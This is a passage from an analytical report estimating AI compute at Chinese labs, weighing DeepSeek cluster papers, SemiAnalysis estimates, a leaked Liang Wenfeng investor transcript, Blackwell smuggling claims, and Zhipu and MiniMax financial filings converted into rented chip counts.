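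The slower NVLink affected how DeepSeek trained V3. The engineers avoided tensor parallelism, which splits single layers across several GPUs and needs constant exchanges between them. They also changed how the model uses its experts. V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, and if those eight were on different servers, the token would cross the network eight times. The engineers therefore divided the experts into eight groups, one per server, and limited each token to four groups. The network then carries at most four copies of each token, and NVLink, still about four times as fast as a network card, passes them on inside each server. This rule is in the published model. It fits DeepSeek's account of its hardware, although a developer with H100s could have chosen it too.

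The network has eight parallel planes. The first GPU in every server connects to the first plane, the second GPU to the second plane, and so on. Each plane is a two-layer fat tree of 64-port switches, which can serve 64 × 32 = 2,048 GPUs, so eight planes can serve 16,384. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek installed "just over two thousand" GPUs because of "policy and regulatory constraints". They don't name a rule, but US restrictions ended H800 sales to China in October 2023 and could plausibly have cut DeepSeek's order short.

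The 16,384 is only how many GPUs the design could connect, and DeepSeek never said it owned that many.

When the engineers rewired the cluster as a single network for comparison, training speed changed by only 0.1%. The advantage of separate planes is their lower price, which the engineers estimate at $4,390 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer tree.

They also list what held them back:

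- Data going from one plane to another has to pass through a second GPU's network card in the same server, which adds delay.
- Their network cards could not combine several planes into one connection, as the ideal version of the design requires.
- During inference, data coming from main memory competes with network traffic for the same PCIe connection, and the hardware has no way to give one priority.
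- Hopper GPUs add up 8-bit products with limited precision. Correcting for this means moving partial results between different units on the chip, which takes time.

An and colleagues had outlined a different successor to Fire-Flyer 2. It would have used PCIe cards and possibly four planes of cheaper Ethernet switches, enough to connect 32,768 GPUs. The GPUs in the V3 cluster are not PCIe cards and are not connected by Ethernet switches, so a design in a builder's paper is weak evidence that the builder bought that hardware.

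An and colleagues also describe only part of DeepSeek's hardware, the A100s, though they published after the company had released V2, the predecessor of V3. According to Baptista, DeepSeek claimed to have trained both models on H800s and H20s. A 2024 estimate of the company's fleet based on Fire-Flyer 2 alone would therefore have missed the machines that trained its main models. An and colleagues say Fire-Flyer 2 supported work on DeepSeek's models, including V2. That work may have consisted of experiments and smaller runs. Whether the A100s are still in use in late 2026 is unknown.

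### Who pays, and where the machines stand

High-Flyer paid for both Fire-Flyer clusters. Liang called High-Flyer "one of our funders" when DeepSeek started in 2023, and in July 2024 he said DeepSeek had no plans to raise money soon, because its problem was the embargo on advanced chips. Baptista could not establish how much High-Flyer had put in, but found that Liang held 55% of the fund and 99% of its votes. The fund also owned patents on clusters for AI training. Because Liang controls both companies, it may matter little in practice which one owns a given server, but anyone searching purchase records has to look under both names.

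Liang put electricity and maintenance at about 1% of the hardware's cost per year, which would be 10 million yuan for Fire-Flyer 2 if its hardware cost 1 billion. A constant 3 megawatts comes to 26 million kilowatt-hours a year, so 10 million yuan would cover the electricity alone only at 0.38 yuan per kilowatt-hour or less, which is cheap for eastern China. Either Liang's estimate was low, the hardware cost more than 1 billion yuan, or the machines are somewhere with cheap power.

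Neither engineering paper gives a location. Liang's remark about a server room suggests that High-Flyer runs its own site, but An and colleagues count rack rental among the running costs, so it may rent space in someone else's building. Outsiders know little about where the data centres are. In Interconnect's April 2026 newsletter article *Why is DeepSeek hiring in Ulanqab*, an analyst writes of having assumed that they were mainly in Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, or in Beijing.

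That author changed his mind after DeepSeek advertised for data-centre engineers in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, one of the eight hub regions. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* also mentions a DeepSeek vacancy in the region. Yicai's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure* reports that by August 2026 DeepSeek was recruiting specialists in electrical systems, cooling and civil engineering for posts in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab. Such advertisements are good evidence that a company is building or running a facility, but they don't show which chips are inside or where the A100s and H800s are.

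The plans for Ulanqab are much larger. Oladimeji (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people, describes a 1-gigawatt data centre, with roughly 300 times the power of Fire-Flyer 2, that DeepSeek hopes to have partly running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), also citing unnamed people, gives a figure of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a site DeepSeek is building in the region. Depending on the chip version, that would equal 69,000 to 88,000 H100s by peak 16-bit speed, at least 33 times the cluster that trained V3.

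## Testing claims about total holdings: DeepSeek's Hopper and Blackwell chips

DeepSeek's engineers have published descriptions of two clusters, which together contain about 12,000 accelerators. Since late 2024, people outside the company have claimed that it has four or five times as many, and some have accused it of obtaining them in violation of US export rules.

### How the 50,000 figure spread

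Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote on social media in late 2024 that DeepSeek had over 50,000 Hopper GPUs. He gave no source. Hopper GPUs range from the slow H20 to the faster H100, so the total computing power of DeepSeek's chips remained unclear.

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American company Scale AI, made a more specific claim to the American broadcaster CNBC. Zafar, in *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*, quotes him as saying his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't discuss because of US export controls. Wang didn't give a source.

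In SemiAnalysis's full estimate, published on 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that 50,000 Hoppers were "not the same as 50,000 H100". They believed DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with orders for many more H20s. *DeepSeek*, an article on the German technology site heise, gives SemiAnalysis's full breakdown, which also includes 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s, for a total of 60,000 chips. heise suspects that Wang mistook "Hopper" for "H100".

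The four parts of the estimate have very different support:

- **10,000 A100s.** High-Flyer's own publications describe them.
- **10,000 H800s.** Nvidia could lawfully sell these to China until October 2023, and DeepSeek has documented 2,048. Its engineers' explanation that regulation had kept that cluster small is a little odd if the company had another 8,000 elsewhere.
- **30,000 H20s.** These were lawful and plentiful. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's output at over a million in nine months, so DeepSeek would have needed 3% of it at most. But they wrote of orders, and the US government halted sales less than three months later. Some of the 30,000 may never have arrived.
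- **10,000 H100s.** Nvidia has not been allowed to sell these to China since October 2022. heise attributes them to the grey market. SemiAnalysis published no invoice, seller or shipping record.

For details, Patel and colleagues refer readers to their Accelerator Model, which SemiAnalysis sells. The firm follows the chip trade closely and may well have good information, but a reader of the article can't check it. Patel and colleagues are "confident" that DeepSeek had put more than $500 million into GPUs, but only "believe" the count of 50,000. They put the cost of all the servers at about $1.6 billion, more than eleven times what High-Flyer paid for Fire-Flyer 2. That is roughly $27,000 for each of the 60,000 chips, and at that average price $500 million would buy fewer than 19,000. The claim they were surest of therefore supports a much smaller fleet than the headline number.

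They also noted that the first R1 paper gave no training compute, and reasoned that disclosing it would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than its public story suggested. DeepSeek later published the figure, which was only about 5% of the compute used to train V3. If that figure is accurate, disclosing it earlier would not have revealed extra GPUs.

### What DeepSeek, Nvidia and Congress have disclosed

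DeepSeek has never published a total for its chips. The work it has described needs at least about 2,000 H800s, and it has also acknowledged using H20s. Patel and colleagues mention job advertisements in which the company boasted of access to tens of thousands of GPUs without usage limits. The claim is useful because it comes from DeepSeek, but recruiters have a reason to exaggerate, and 10,000 of those GPUs would be its A100s.

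In June 2025, according to Asia Times, Reuters cited three unnamed sources who said DeepSeek had been able to get H100s after the US ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Their account contradicts Wang's claim and is compatible with SemiAnalysis's figure of 10,000, but it is equally compatible with a few hundred. Nvidia told Reuters that its own review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia knows what it sold and to whom, but it sells mostly through server makers and distributors and can easily lose track of a chip after the first sale. It also had a strong commercial interest in what the review found.

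In April 2025, the US House select committee on China published a report alleging that DeepSeek had illicitly obtained Nvidia chips to train its models, and opened an investigation into Nvidia's sales across Asia. In January 2026, the committee's chairman said that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with V3 and that this help had produced "major training efficiency gains", according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

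The January statement is more useful than the other for counting chips. Engineers who helped speed up V3's training would have had to know what hardware it ran on, so Nvidia's internal correspondence could confirm or refute DeepSeek's claim that it used 2,048 H800s. The correspondence would be much weaker evidence about DeepSeek's other chips, because DeepSeek had no reason to tell a supplier about any it had obtained improperly.

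### The leaked transcript

In July 2026 a document spread through Chinese chat groups that appeared to record DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talking to investors for almost four hours. If it is genuine, it contains the only known statement of the size of DeepSeek's chip fleet by someone who would certainly know.

The business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published the text as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026). The file dates the meeting to 20 May. Software had transcribed the speech, and an AI model had tidied the transcript without separating the speakers. Huxiu had no recording to check it against, neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and the editors warned that names and numbers might be wrong.

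The best evidence that the document is authentic comes from *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026). An unnamed institution that had invested in DeepSeek told 李 and 温, who work for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were authentic. DeepSeek did not answer their questions.

Bloomberg could not verify the text either. But Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek suspended a second round of fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors. Their sources are anonymous too. The simpler explanation for his frustration is that the comments were his, though a forgery might also have frustrated him.

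Some of the document's contents can be checked against other sources. Liang mentions having 50 billion yuan to spend, equivalent to the $7 billion that Fan and Li report for DeepSeek's first funding round. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, highlights a rule of pricing the service at about six times its cost. DeepSeek's own analysis of February 2025 gave daily revenue of $562,027, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, and daily costs of $87,072, a ratio of 6.5. Both matches are encouraging, but the two figures were public by July, when the document appeared, so a forger could have used them.

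Another test uses a number that nobody had published. Liang estimates that training a model with 800 billion active parameters, his guess for the largest foreign models, would take 50,000 GB300s. Applying the usual formula and assuming the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for its latest large model:

6 × 800 billion × 33 trillion = 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

At 25% utilisation, 50,000 GB300s would do that in 59 days, a normal length for a pre-training run. Whoever produced the estimate understood the arithmetic, and the transcription software transcribed the figures in that passage correctly.

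It did mangle others. In the same passage, Liang talks about training a model as big as "AI", where he must have named a company. Elsewhere he refers to a "V3.2 Flash", although DeepSeek's Flash model belongs to the V4 series. The evidence suggests that the meeting was real and the text is mostly faithful, but any single name or number could still be wrong.

### What Liang said about the fleet

Liang says DeepSeek has about 20,000 "H等效" ("H-equivalent") cards. He gives the number twice, which makes a transcription error less likely. He says most of the cards had arrived in the previous month or two, and many machines might still be on their way. He describes DeepSeek's total computing power in 2025 as fairly small, and says the company will receive further large batches over the next few months, "basically all" of them from Nvidia.

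Liang also says that DeepSeek built all its clusters itself, so the 20,000 figure probably doesn't omit any large rented cluster. He would like to spend all the new money on chips within six months but doubts that he can find enough. He would consider spending 20 billion yuan in 2026 an outstanding result for his purchasing department. At the mainland asking prices that Reuters found in November 2026, that sum would buy about 1,000 eight-chip Blackwell servers, equivalent to about 18,000 H100s, so even this best case would only roughly double DeepSeek's fleet.

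Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s. Liang says the big internet companies need Huawei's products more than he does, because DeepSeek can buy some "不合规的卡", which ChinaTalk translates as "noncompliant chips". The phrase most naturally means chips that break US export rules, but Liang could have meant chips that go against Chinese guidance, since Chinese officials were also discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips at the time. He doesn't specify the chips, the seller or the quantity.

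The dates slightly support the first reading. The first H200s under Chinese import licences reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, whereas most of DeepSeek's cards had arrived by May. If those were Nvidia cards, as the later batches were to be, they are very unlikely to have been H200s imported under those licences. H20s were available under US licence, but 10,000 H100-equivalents would require about 67,000 of them. The remaining possibilities are older Hoppers bought second-hand inside China and chips that entered the country illegally.

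Liang had reasons to distort the figure. He was explaining to investors why DeepSeek needed their money, and a shortage of chips was his main explanation for why it trailed American companies. But misleading new shareholders about the company's main asset would have been risky. The host also asked everyone present not to share sensitive numbers, and specifically mentioned the number of cards, which suggests that the people in the meeting believed the figure.

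### Do 50,000 and 20,000 agree?

Liang's figure of 20,000 does not necessarily contradict SemiAnalysis's 50,000. The SemiAnalysis fleet includes H20s, which are slow at arithmetic, so converting it to H100-equivalents shrinks it considerably. The table also shows a conversion by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for inference.

| Chips in the SemiAnalysis estimate | Number | H100-equivalents (16-bit speed) | Same, by memory bandwidth |
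|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | 35,800 |
| All Hoppers | 50,000 | 24,500 | 55,800 |

Weighted by arithmetic speed, the total is 20,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500, or 27,700 with the old A100s. SemiAnalysis and Liang may therefore have been describing roughly the same fleet, one counting chips and the other counting capacity, but this interpretation has three weaknesses, the last of which is serious.

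Liang doesn't define "H-equivalent". Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* and other press reports replaced it with "H100", which is a sensible guess. The H800 and H200 have the same 16-bit speed as the H100, so the total would be the same if he meant either of those. He is unlikely to have meant the H20, because if most of 20,000 H20-equivalents were new, the older fleet would have amounted to fewer than 1,500 H100s, less than the cluster that trained V3. He could also have been counting every Hopper as one card, in which case his 20,000 would directly contradict the 50,000.

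The right conversion also depends on what the chips are used for. For serving users, 30,000 H20s may be worth more than 30,000 H100s, as the last column of the table shows. Patel and colleagues noted that DeepSeek already found H20s more efficient than H100s for inference. Someone running the company might therefore not count an H20 as 0.15 of an H100, and Liang gives no indication of how he calculated his figure.

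The worst problem is the timing. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 24,500 H-equivalents is from January 2025, almost 16 months before the meeting, and according to Liang most of his 20,000 had only just arrived. DeepSeek would therefore have had fewer than 10,000 before about March 2026, less than half of SemiAnalysis's earlier estimate.

A fleet that size could still include much of what SemiAnalysis listed. The 2,048 documented H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s come to 2,048 + 4,500 + 3,200 = 9,748 H100-equivalents. The fleet could not then also include 10,000 H100s or the other 8,000 H800s. So if the transcript is accurate and the unit means what it seems to mean, the SemiAnalysis estimate was probably about right on the legal, slower chips and too high on the fast ones.

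Other explanations could account for part of the gap. SemiAnalysis counted chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, and Liang may have left out those that the fund uses for trading. He may also have excluded machines reserved for inference, or DeepSeek may have sold some of its older ones. But the near-match between 20,000 and 24,500 is a coincidence, so neither number is evidence for the other.

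Wang's claim of 50,000 H100s is the hardest to reconcile with the other accounts. That many chips would be twice the SemiAnalysis estimate by arithmetic speed, two and a half times Liang's figure for a later date, and more than Reuters's sources thought possible.

### Did DeepSeek train V4 on Blackwell chips?

Exporting Blackwell chips to China has never been legal. In December 2025 the American technology publication The Information reported, in *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand of them, citing six people with knowledge of the matter. They said buyers sent servers to data centres in countries that could lawfully receive them, then took the servers apart and smuggled the pieces into China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds, from the same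 story, that companies that develop server equipment inspected the servers before they left.

Those inspections were the industry's response to smuggling. A year earlier, according to Asia Times, Nvidia had asked the server makers Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the machines they had bought. Such checks can't detect servers that are moved afterward.

Nvidia called the scheme "farfetched" and said it had seen no evidence of it and received no tips, but did not deny that DeepSeek has the chips. The quantities are not implausible. Four thousand chips would fill 500 eight-chip servers, and Reuters later found asking prices for Blackwell servers on the mainland, which shows that some were getting through.

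The second claim came on 23 February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably clustered at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment this time, and DeepSeek did not respond. Reuters expected the model within about a week, but DeepSeek did not release V4 until late April.

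The official might have had good intelligence, or might have relied on the same people who had spoken to The Information, in which case the two reports are not independent. Washington was debating H200 sales to China at the time, so the claim was useful to people on more than one side. Saif Khan, a former White House official, told Reuters that China's "reliance on smuggled Blackwells" showed how much H200 approvals would help it. Khan assumed the claim was true and offered no new evidence for it.

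The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators of its use of American chips. That prediction makes the claim harder to test, because anyone who accepts it can attribute a lack of indicators in the model to their removal.

### What the V4 report reveals about its hardware

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes the new models, has no section on the training cluster in its infrastructure chapter. The omission is striking because DeepSeek had been so open about V3's cluster. DeepSeek might have wanted to hide Blackwell chips. It might equally have wanted to avoid drawing attention in China to its dependence on Nvidia, or to stay out of a political argument in Washington.

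The chapter does say that DeepSeek "validated" a method on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend chips. The method overlaps communication with calculation when a model's experts sit on different chips. The reported speed-ups, 1.5 to 1.73 times in general and up to 1.96 times in special cases, are for inference and for generating answers during reinforcement learning. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* presented this validation as a symbolic break with Nvidia, but it also refers to "inference adaptation" on Ascend. None of this shows which chips DeepSeek used for pre-training.

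Some technical details narrow the choice, though not by enough:

- One piece of DeepSeek's inference software lets groups of processing units on a chip read each other's memory directly. Among Nvidia's chips, only Hopper and later generations can do this. DeepSeek designed its software to give identical results in pre-training, post-training and inference, so it probably used similar Nvidia chips for all three. They could be H800s or Blackwells.
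- DeepSeek stores the weights of V4's experts as 4-bit numbers, a format that Blackwell handles directly and Hopper does not. But it introduced that format during post-training, and software can imitate 4-bit rounding on older chips. DeepSeek's stated purpose was to save memory and computation.
- V4 drops V3's rule that limited each token to experts on four servers. By DeepSeek's own rule, each gigabyte per second of bandwidth can keep up with 6.1 TFLOPS of calculation. The 50 GB/s network card that served each H800 in the V3 cluster could therefore keep up with 307 TFLOPS, compared with the chip's 8-bit peak of 1,979.

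The removal of the limit is the most suggestive detail, because it makes more sense on machines with faster links between many chips, such as Nvidia's large Blackwell systems. But DeepSeek also says it redesigned how it divides the model among chips to keep training efficient, and V3's chips ran far below their peak most of the time anyway. DeepSeek seems more likely than not to have moved away from the old cluster, but the new one could consist of H100s or H200s.

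The amount of computation doesn't settle the question either. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters, so:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about three times what V3 needed. At the same 35% utilisation, the V3 cluster would have taken 158 days. At 25% utilisation, 10,000 H800s would have taken 45 days, and 4,000 B300s would have taken 50 days. All of these are feasible, so DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro without Blackwell chips.

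In the transcript, Liang also says that DeepSeek trained "V3" on Nvidia cards using a programming language called TileLang instead of Nvidia's software. This doesn't fit V3, whose 2024 report describes code written with Nvidia's own tools. It fits V4 well, since DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-V4* that it replaced most of its small operations with TileLang code. If the transcription software got the version number wrong, as it seems to have done with "V3.2 Flash", then Liang was telling investors that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia chips. He could also have meant V3.2, which came between V3 and V4. Either way, he didn't say which Nvidia chips DeepSeek used.

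His figure for the fleet also limits the Blackwell claim. DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H-equivalents before the spring 2026 deliveries, by which time it must have finished most of V4's pre-training. Subtracting the 2,048 H800s leaves room for at most about 3,400 Blackwells, counting each as 2.3 H-equivalents. The claim of "several thousand" just about fits if DeepSeek had few other fast chips, but not if it also had the 20,000 H800s and H100s in the SemiAnalysis estimate. Liang's figure is compatible with The Information's claim, and that claim is compatible with SemiAnalysis's estimate, but all three can be true only if "H-equivalent" has a different meaning.

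On this evidence, DeepSeek very likely trained V4 on Nvidia chips, and it is plausible but unproven that they were Blackwells. The accounts of seven anonymous people, including the official, outweigh Nvidia's denial, which covers only what the company has seen. However, none of the seven has produced a document, and nothing in V4 itself requires Blackwells.

### Evidence that would decide

The total fleet is easier to check, because DeepSeek has been preparing to sell shares to the public and a prospectus would normally state its yearly spending on equipment. Fan and Li reported in July 2026 that it might file as early as that year, though ChinaTalk has since written that Liang pushed the plan back. The SemiAnalysis estimate implies about $1.6 billion of servers by early 2025, whereas a fleet of under 10,000 H-equivalents before spring 2026 would probably have cost a few hundred million dollars.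 Even rough accounts would distinguish between these estimates, as long as they covered machines that High-Flyer owns and DeepSeek uses.

Serial numbers would be the strongest evidence for the Blackwells. Nvidia and the server makers can match a serial number to its first buyer, so a photograph of a label inside a Chinese data centre, or shipping records in a smuggling prosecution, would show that the chips were there and how they got there. The US government could also publish the evidence its official relied on.

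Proof that the chips were in Inner Mongolia would not show that they trained V4. Establishing that would require logs from the training run or a disclosure of chip-hours by type, like the one DeepSeek eventually gave for R1. Software written for Blackwell would be weak evidence, because DeepSeek's customers use those chips outside China and its engineers could have tested the code on rented machines abroad. Power use at the data centre wouldn't identify the chips either, though a site drawing only a megawatt or two could not be running thousands of Blackwells at full load.

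## Estimating rented compute from company accounts: Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax on 9 January. To do so, they had to publish audited accounts, which DeepSeek and Moonshot have not done. A company knows what it paid its computing suppliers and has legal reasons not to misstate it to shareholders, so these figures are better evidence than an anonymous estimate. But converting spending into a number of chips requires a guess at the rental price.

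### What the two companies spend

| Period | Zhipu: research (million yuan) | MiniMax: research ($ million) | MiniMax: computing for training ($ million) | MiniMax: computing for inference ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 84 | 10.6 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 529 | 70.0 | 47.2 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 2,195 | 189.0 | 140.6 | 26.0 |
| 2025 | 3,180 | 253 | 142.4 (to September) | 38.0 (to September) |
| January–June 2026 | 2,131 | 296.9 | not given | not given |

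Zhipu's yearly figures come from Stock Analysis' data page *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)*, which uses Zhipu's former legal name. MiniMax's come from its draft listing prospectus, except the 2025 research total, which Taibo reports. The last row comes from each company's unaudited *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

In its prospectus, MiniMax counts computing for training, experiments, evaluation and prototypes as research, and computing that serves users as a cost of sales. Training accounted for 79% of the research budget in the first nine months of 2025, and staff pay accounted for 16%.

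MiniMax owned almost no accelerators at that point. Its property and equipment came to $1.1 million, all office equipment and improvements to rented premises. SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek implies an average of $27,000 a chip, at which a single eight-GPU server would cost over $200,000. MiniMax describes its training software as tailored to "large-scale third-party computing clusters", so it was training its models on other companies' machines.

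That may have changed in 2026. By the end of June the property figure had risen to $74.9 million, and prepayments and other receivables from $17 million to $266 million in six months. MiniMax doesn't explain what it bought. If all $74.9 million went on servers, it would pay for about 2,800 chips at the same average price.

Zhipu has bought more equipment of its own. According to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company*, its capital spending fell by 83.8% in 2025, to 74.7 million yuan, because the company changed how it procures computing power. That implies spending of about 460 million yuan in 2024, enough for some 2,400 chips if it all went on servers. The change came after the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025 (Finterra, 2026), which means suppliers need a licence to ship American technology to the company. Renting leaves the chips with their owner,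 so the listing gave Zhipu a reason to rent, though the company didn't mention the listing when it explained the fall in spending.

Zhipu's capital spending recovered to 391 million yuan in the first half of 2026, but about 360 million of that came from the purchase of Beijing Hongzuan, a company whose assets were almost entirely property and equipment. Zhipu still lists its dependence on outside computing suppliers among its principal risks, because they could cut off service or raise prices. The list doesn't mention US export controls.

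Hong Kong prospectuses often identify suppliers only by letter. But MiniMax's names Alibaba, because Alibaba owns about 13.7% of the company and the exchange's rules require disclosure of large deals with such a shareholder. MiniMax bought $10.0 million of cloud services from Alibaba in 2024 and $58.3 million in the first nine months of 2025. Alibaba's share of MiniMax's computing bill rose from 6% to 32%.

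### From spending to chips

The method is a single division:

average chips rented = yearly spending / (8,760 hours × price per chip-hour)

Suppose a company spends 1.5 billion yuan in a year renting H800s at 14 yuan ($2) per chip per hour. Renting one chip for all 8,760 hours of the year costs 8,760 × 14 = 122,640 yuan, so the company could rent about 12,000 chips for the full year. For a shorter period, the calculation uses the number of hours in that period instead of 8,760.

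Neither company's results include a price per chip-hour. Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for an H800 is a reasonable substitute, and it makes the highest compute estimate twice the lowest.

Computing spending for 2026 also has to be estimated, because neither company separates it from the rest of its research budget. Both disclose total staff costs, and subtracting these from research spending gives a rough figure for computing. The figure should be slightly low, since staff costs include some employees who work in sales or administration. For MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, the same method gives $130 million, 9% below the $142 million the company reported for computing.

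For Zhipu, the subtraction gives 1,095 million yuan for the first half of 2025 and 1,649 million for the first half of 2026. These estimates could be too high or too low, because Zhipu's research spending may include other large items, such as depreciation on its own machines.

| Company and period | Computing for research ($ million) | H800s at $3.00 an hour | H800s at $1.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
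| MiniMax, 2023 | 47 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| MiniMax, 2024 | 141 | 5,400 | 10,700 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 | 7,200 | 14,500 |
| MiniMax, January–June 2026 | 228 (estimated) | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| Zhipu, January–June 2025 | 152 (estimated) | 11,700 | 23,300 |
| Zhipu, January–June 2026 | 245 (estimated) | 18,800 | 37,700 |

The Zhipu rows convert yuan at 7.2 to the dollar for 2025 and 6.72 for 2026, the rate in its own announcement.

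The lower counts are more likely for 2026 because chips were scarce. Caixin Global (2026) reports that both companies raised the prices of their model services amid strong demand and limited computing capacity, and mainland asking prices for H200 servers had roughly tripled by November. If rents rose above $3.00 an hour, even the lower counts are too high.

Zhipu's two rows can be checked against a figure in its announcement, the "compute multiplier", which is the revenue from its online model services for each yuan it spends on computing for training and inference. The company says this multiplier grew about 14-fold in a year. That revenue grew 28-fold, from 29 million to 825 million yuan, so spending on computing must have roughly doubled. Adding the cost of running those services to the estimates for research gives 1,124 million yuan for the first half of 2025 and 2,271 million for the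 first half of 2026, a 2.02-fold increase. The close match supports the estimated growth rate. It is weaker evidence for the amounts themselves, since the same proportional error in both years would cancel out.

Denain and Wu's figure for MiniMax in their comparison of research budgets may be too low. They use $141 million, which equals the company's training bill for calendar 2024. But their comparison covers October 2024 to September 2025, and the prospectus figures for that period add up to $180 million. With that total, final training runs would account for about 18% of MiniMax's research computing instead of 22.6%.

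### What distorts the count

Companies often pay for computing before or after they use it. Zhipu's prepayments "for computing service fee and others" rose from 116 million to 1,244 million yuan in the first half of 2026, while its unpaid computing bills rose from 727 million to 1,427 million. If the prepayments were all for computing, Zhipu paid suppliers about 430 million yuan more than the value of the services it used, and its cash payments would overstate its use by about a fifth. The expense lines in the tables avoid this error because they record services when the company uses them.

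The prepayments are informative about the future, though. At $2 an hour, 1,244 million yuan would rent about 10,600 H800s for a year.

A customer that commits to thousands of chips for a year or more will normally pay less than the advertised rate, so dividing its spending by that rate gives too few chips. Companies seldom disclose these discounts in their accounts, so the calculation needs a low price as well as a high one. MiniMax, however, says it pays Alibaba's standard rates, which are comparable with those of other providers.

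Subsidies have a similar effect. Many Chinese local governments issue computing vouchers that pay part of a developer's rental bill. Accounting rules let a company either report the grant as income or subtract it from the expense. If the company subtracts it, the reported expense understates how much computing it rented. With a voucher covering 30% of the cost, the company in the first example would be renting about 17,500 chips for its 1.5 billion yuan instead of 12,000.

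Grants reported as income are easier to spot. Zhipu's "other income" was 41 million yuan in the first half of 2026, and the company attributes the increase to bank interest, so any vouchers in that line were small compared with 1,649 million yuan of research computing. It also had 173 million yuan of deferred income, where companies often record grants they have received but not yet counted as income. MiniMax lists interest, currency gains and investment gains as its main other income in 2024, with no line for grants. If it used vouchers, it probably subtracted them from the bill.

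A company could also book the cost of serving users as research, which would inflate the estimate of training compute and make the profit margin on its services look unusually high. The reported margins show no obvious sign of this. Zhipu's gross margin on online revenue was 24.6% in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's overall gross margin was 17.9%. But "training" spending includes the text generation needed for reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data, so not all of it pays for clusters.

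The formula also assumes that all the money rents one type of chip. This assumption fails badly for Zhipu, which reports running inference on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Its online services cost 622 million yuan to run in the first half of 2026. Spread over 100,000 chips for six months, that is 1.43 yuan, or about $0.21, per chip-hour. At $2 an hour, the same money would have rented fewer than 11,000 H800s.

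Such a low price is hard to believe for a chip that can serve a large model. Zhipu probably didn't have the whole cluster working for most of the period. It says its first full deployment of Chinese chips for very heavy traffic was for GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August. Some of the chips may also be small, or another company may pay part of their cost.

Zhipu's descriptions of the Chinese chips' performance don't show how much computing power to count for each one. In its results for 2025, Knowledge Atlas, as the company was then called, said its models ran as efficiently on Chinese chips as on the best foreign ones. By August 2026 it was claiming comparable value for money in coding tasks and naming the chips' memory capacity and bandwidth as the main constraint. A chip can offer good value because it is cheap, so each one could still do much less work than an H800.

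Finally, a computing bill doesn't show where the chips are or how many clusters they form, and disclosures about suppliers help only a little. MiniMax capped its 2026 purchases from Alibaba at $115 million, just over a third of what it appears to have spent on computing in the first half of that year. Unless it raised the cap, most of the new capacity came from suppliers not named in the interim results.

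### Comparing the estimates with known training runs

MiniMax released M1, a reasoning model, in June 2025. It said the reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $534,700 in rent. That is about 258,000 chip-hours at $2.07 each. This price is the most useful part of the disclosure for the spending method because it comes from MiniMax itself. At $2.07 an hour, the company's training bill for the first nine months of 2025 would have covered the rent on about 10,500 H800s. MiniMax may have used a typical market price instead of its own invoices, as DeepSeek did for V3, but the figure supports the middle of the range.

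The number of chips used for M1's reinforcement learning is a weaker check on the fleet estimate. The run used about 5% of the estimated fleet for three weeks and cost 0.4% of the nine-month training bill, so it is equally consistent with a fleet of 2,000 chips or 10,000. It also excludes the pre-training of M1's underlying model.

Zhipu has disclosed enough about GLM-5.3-Flash for a similar comparison. The model has 18 billion active parameters, and the pre-training data is on the scale of 30 trillion tokens. If Zhipu trained on the data once:

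6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion = 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

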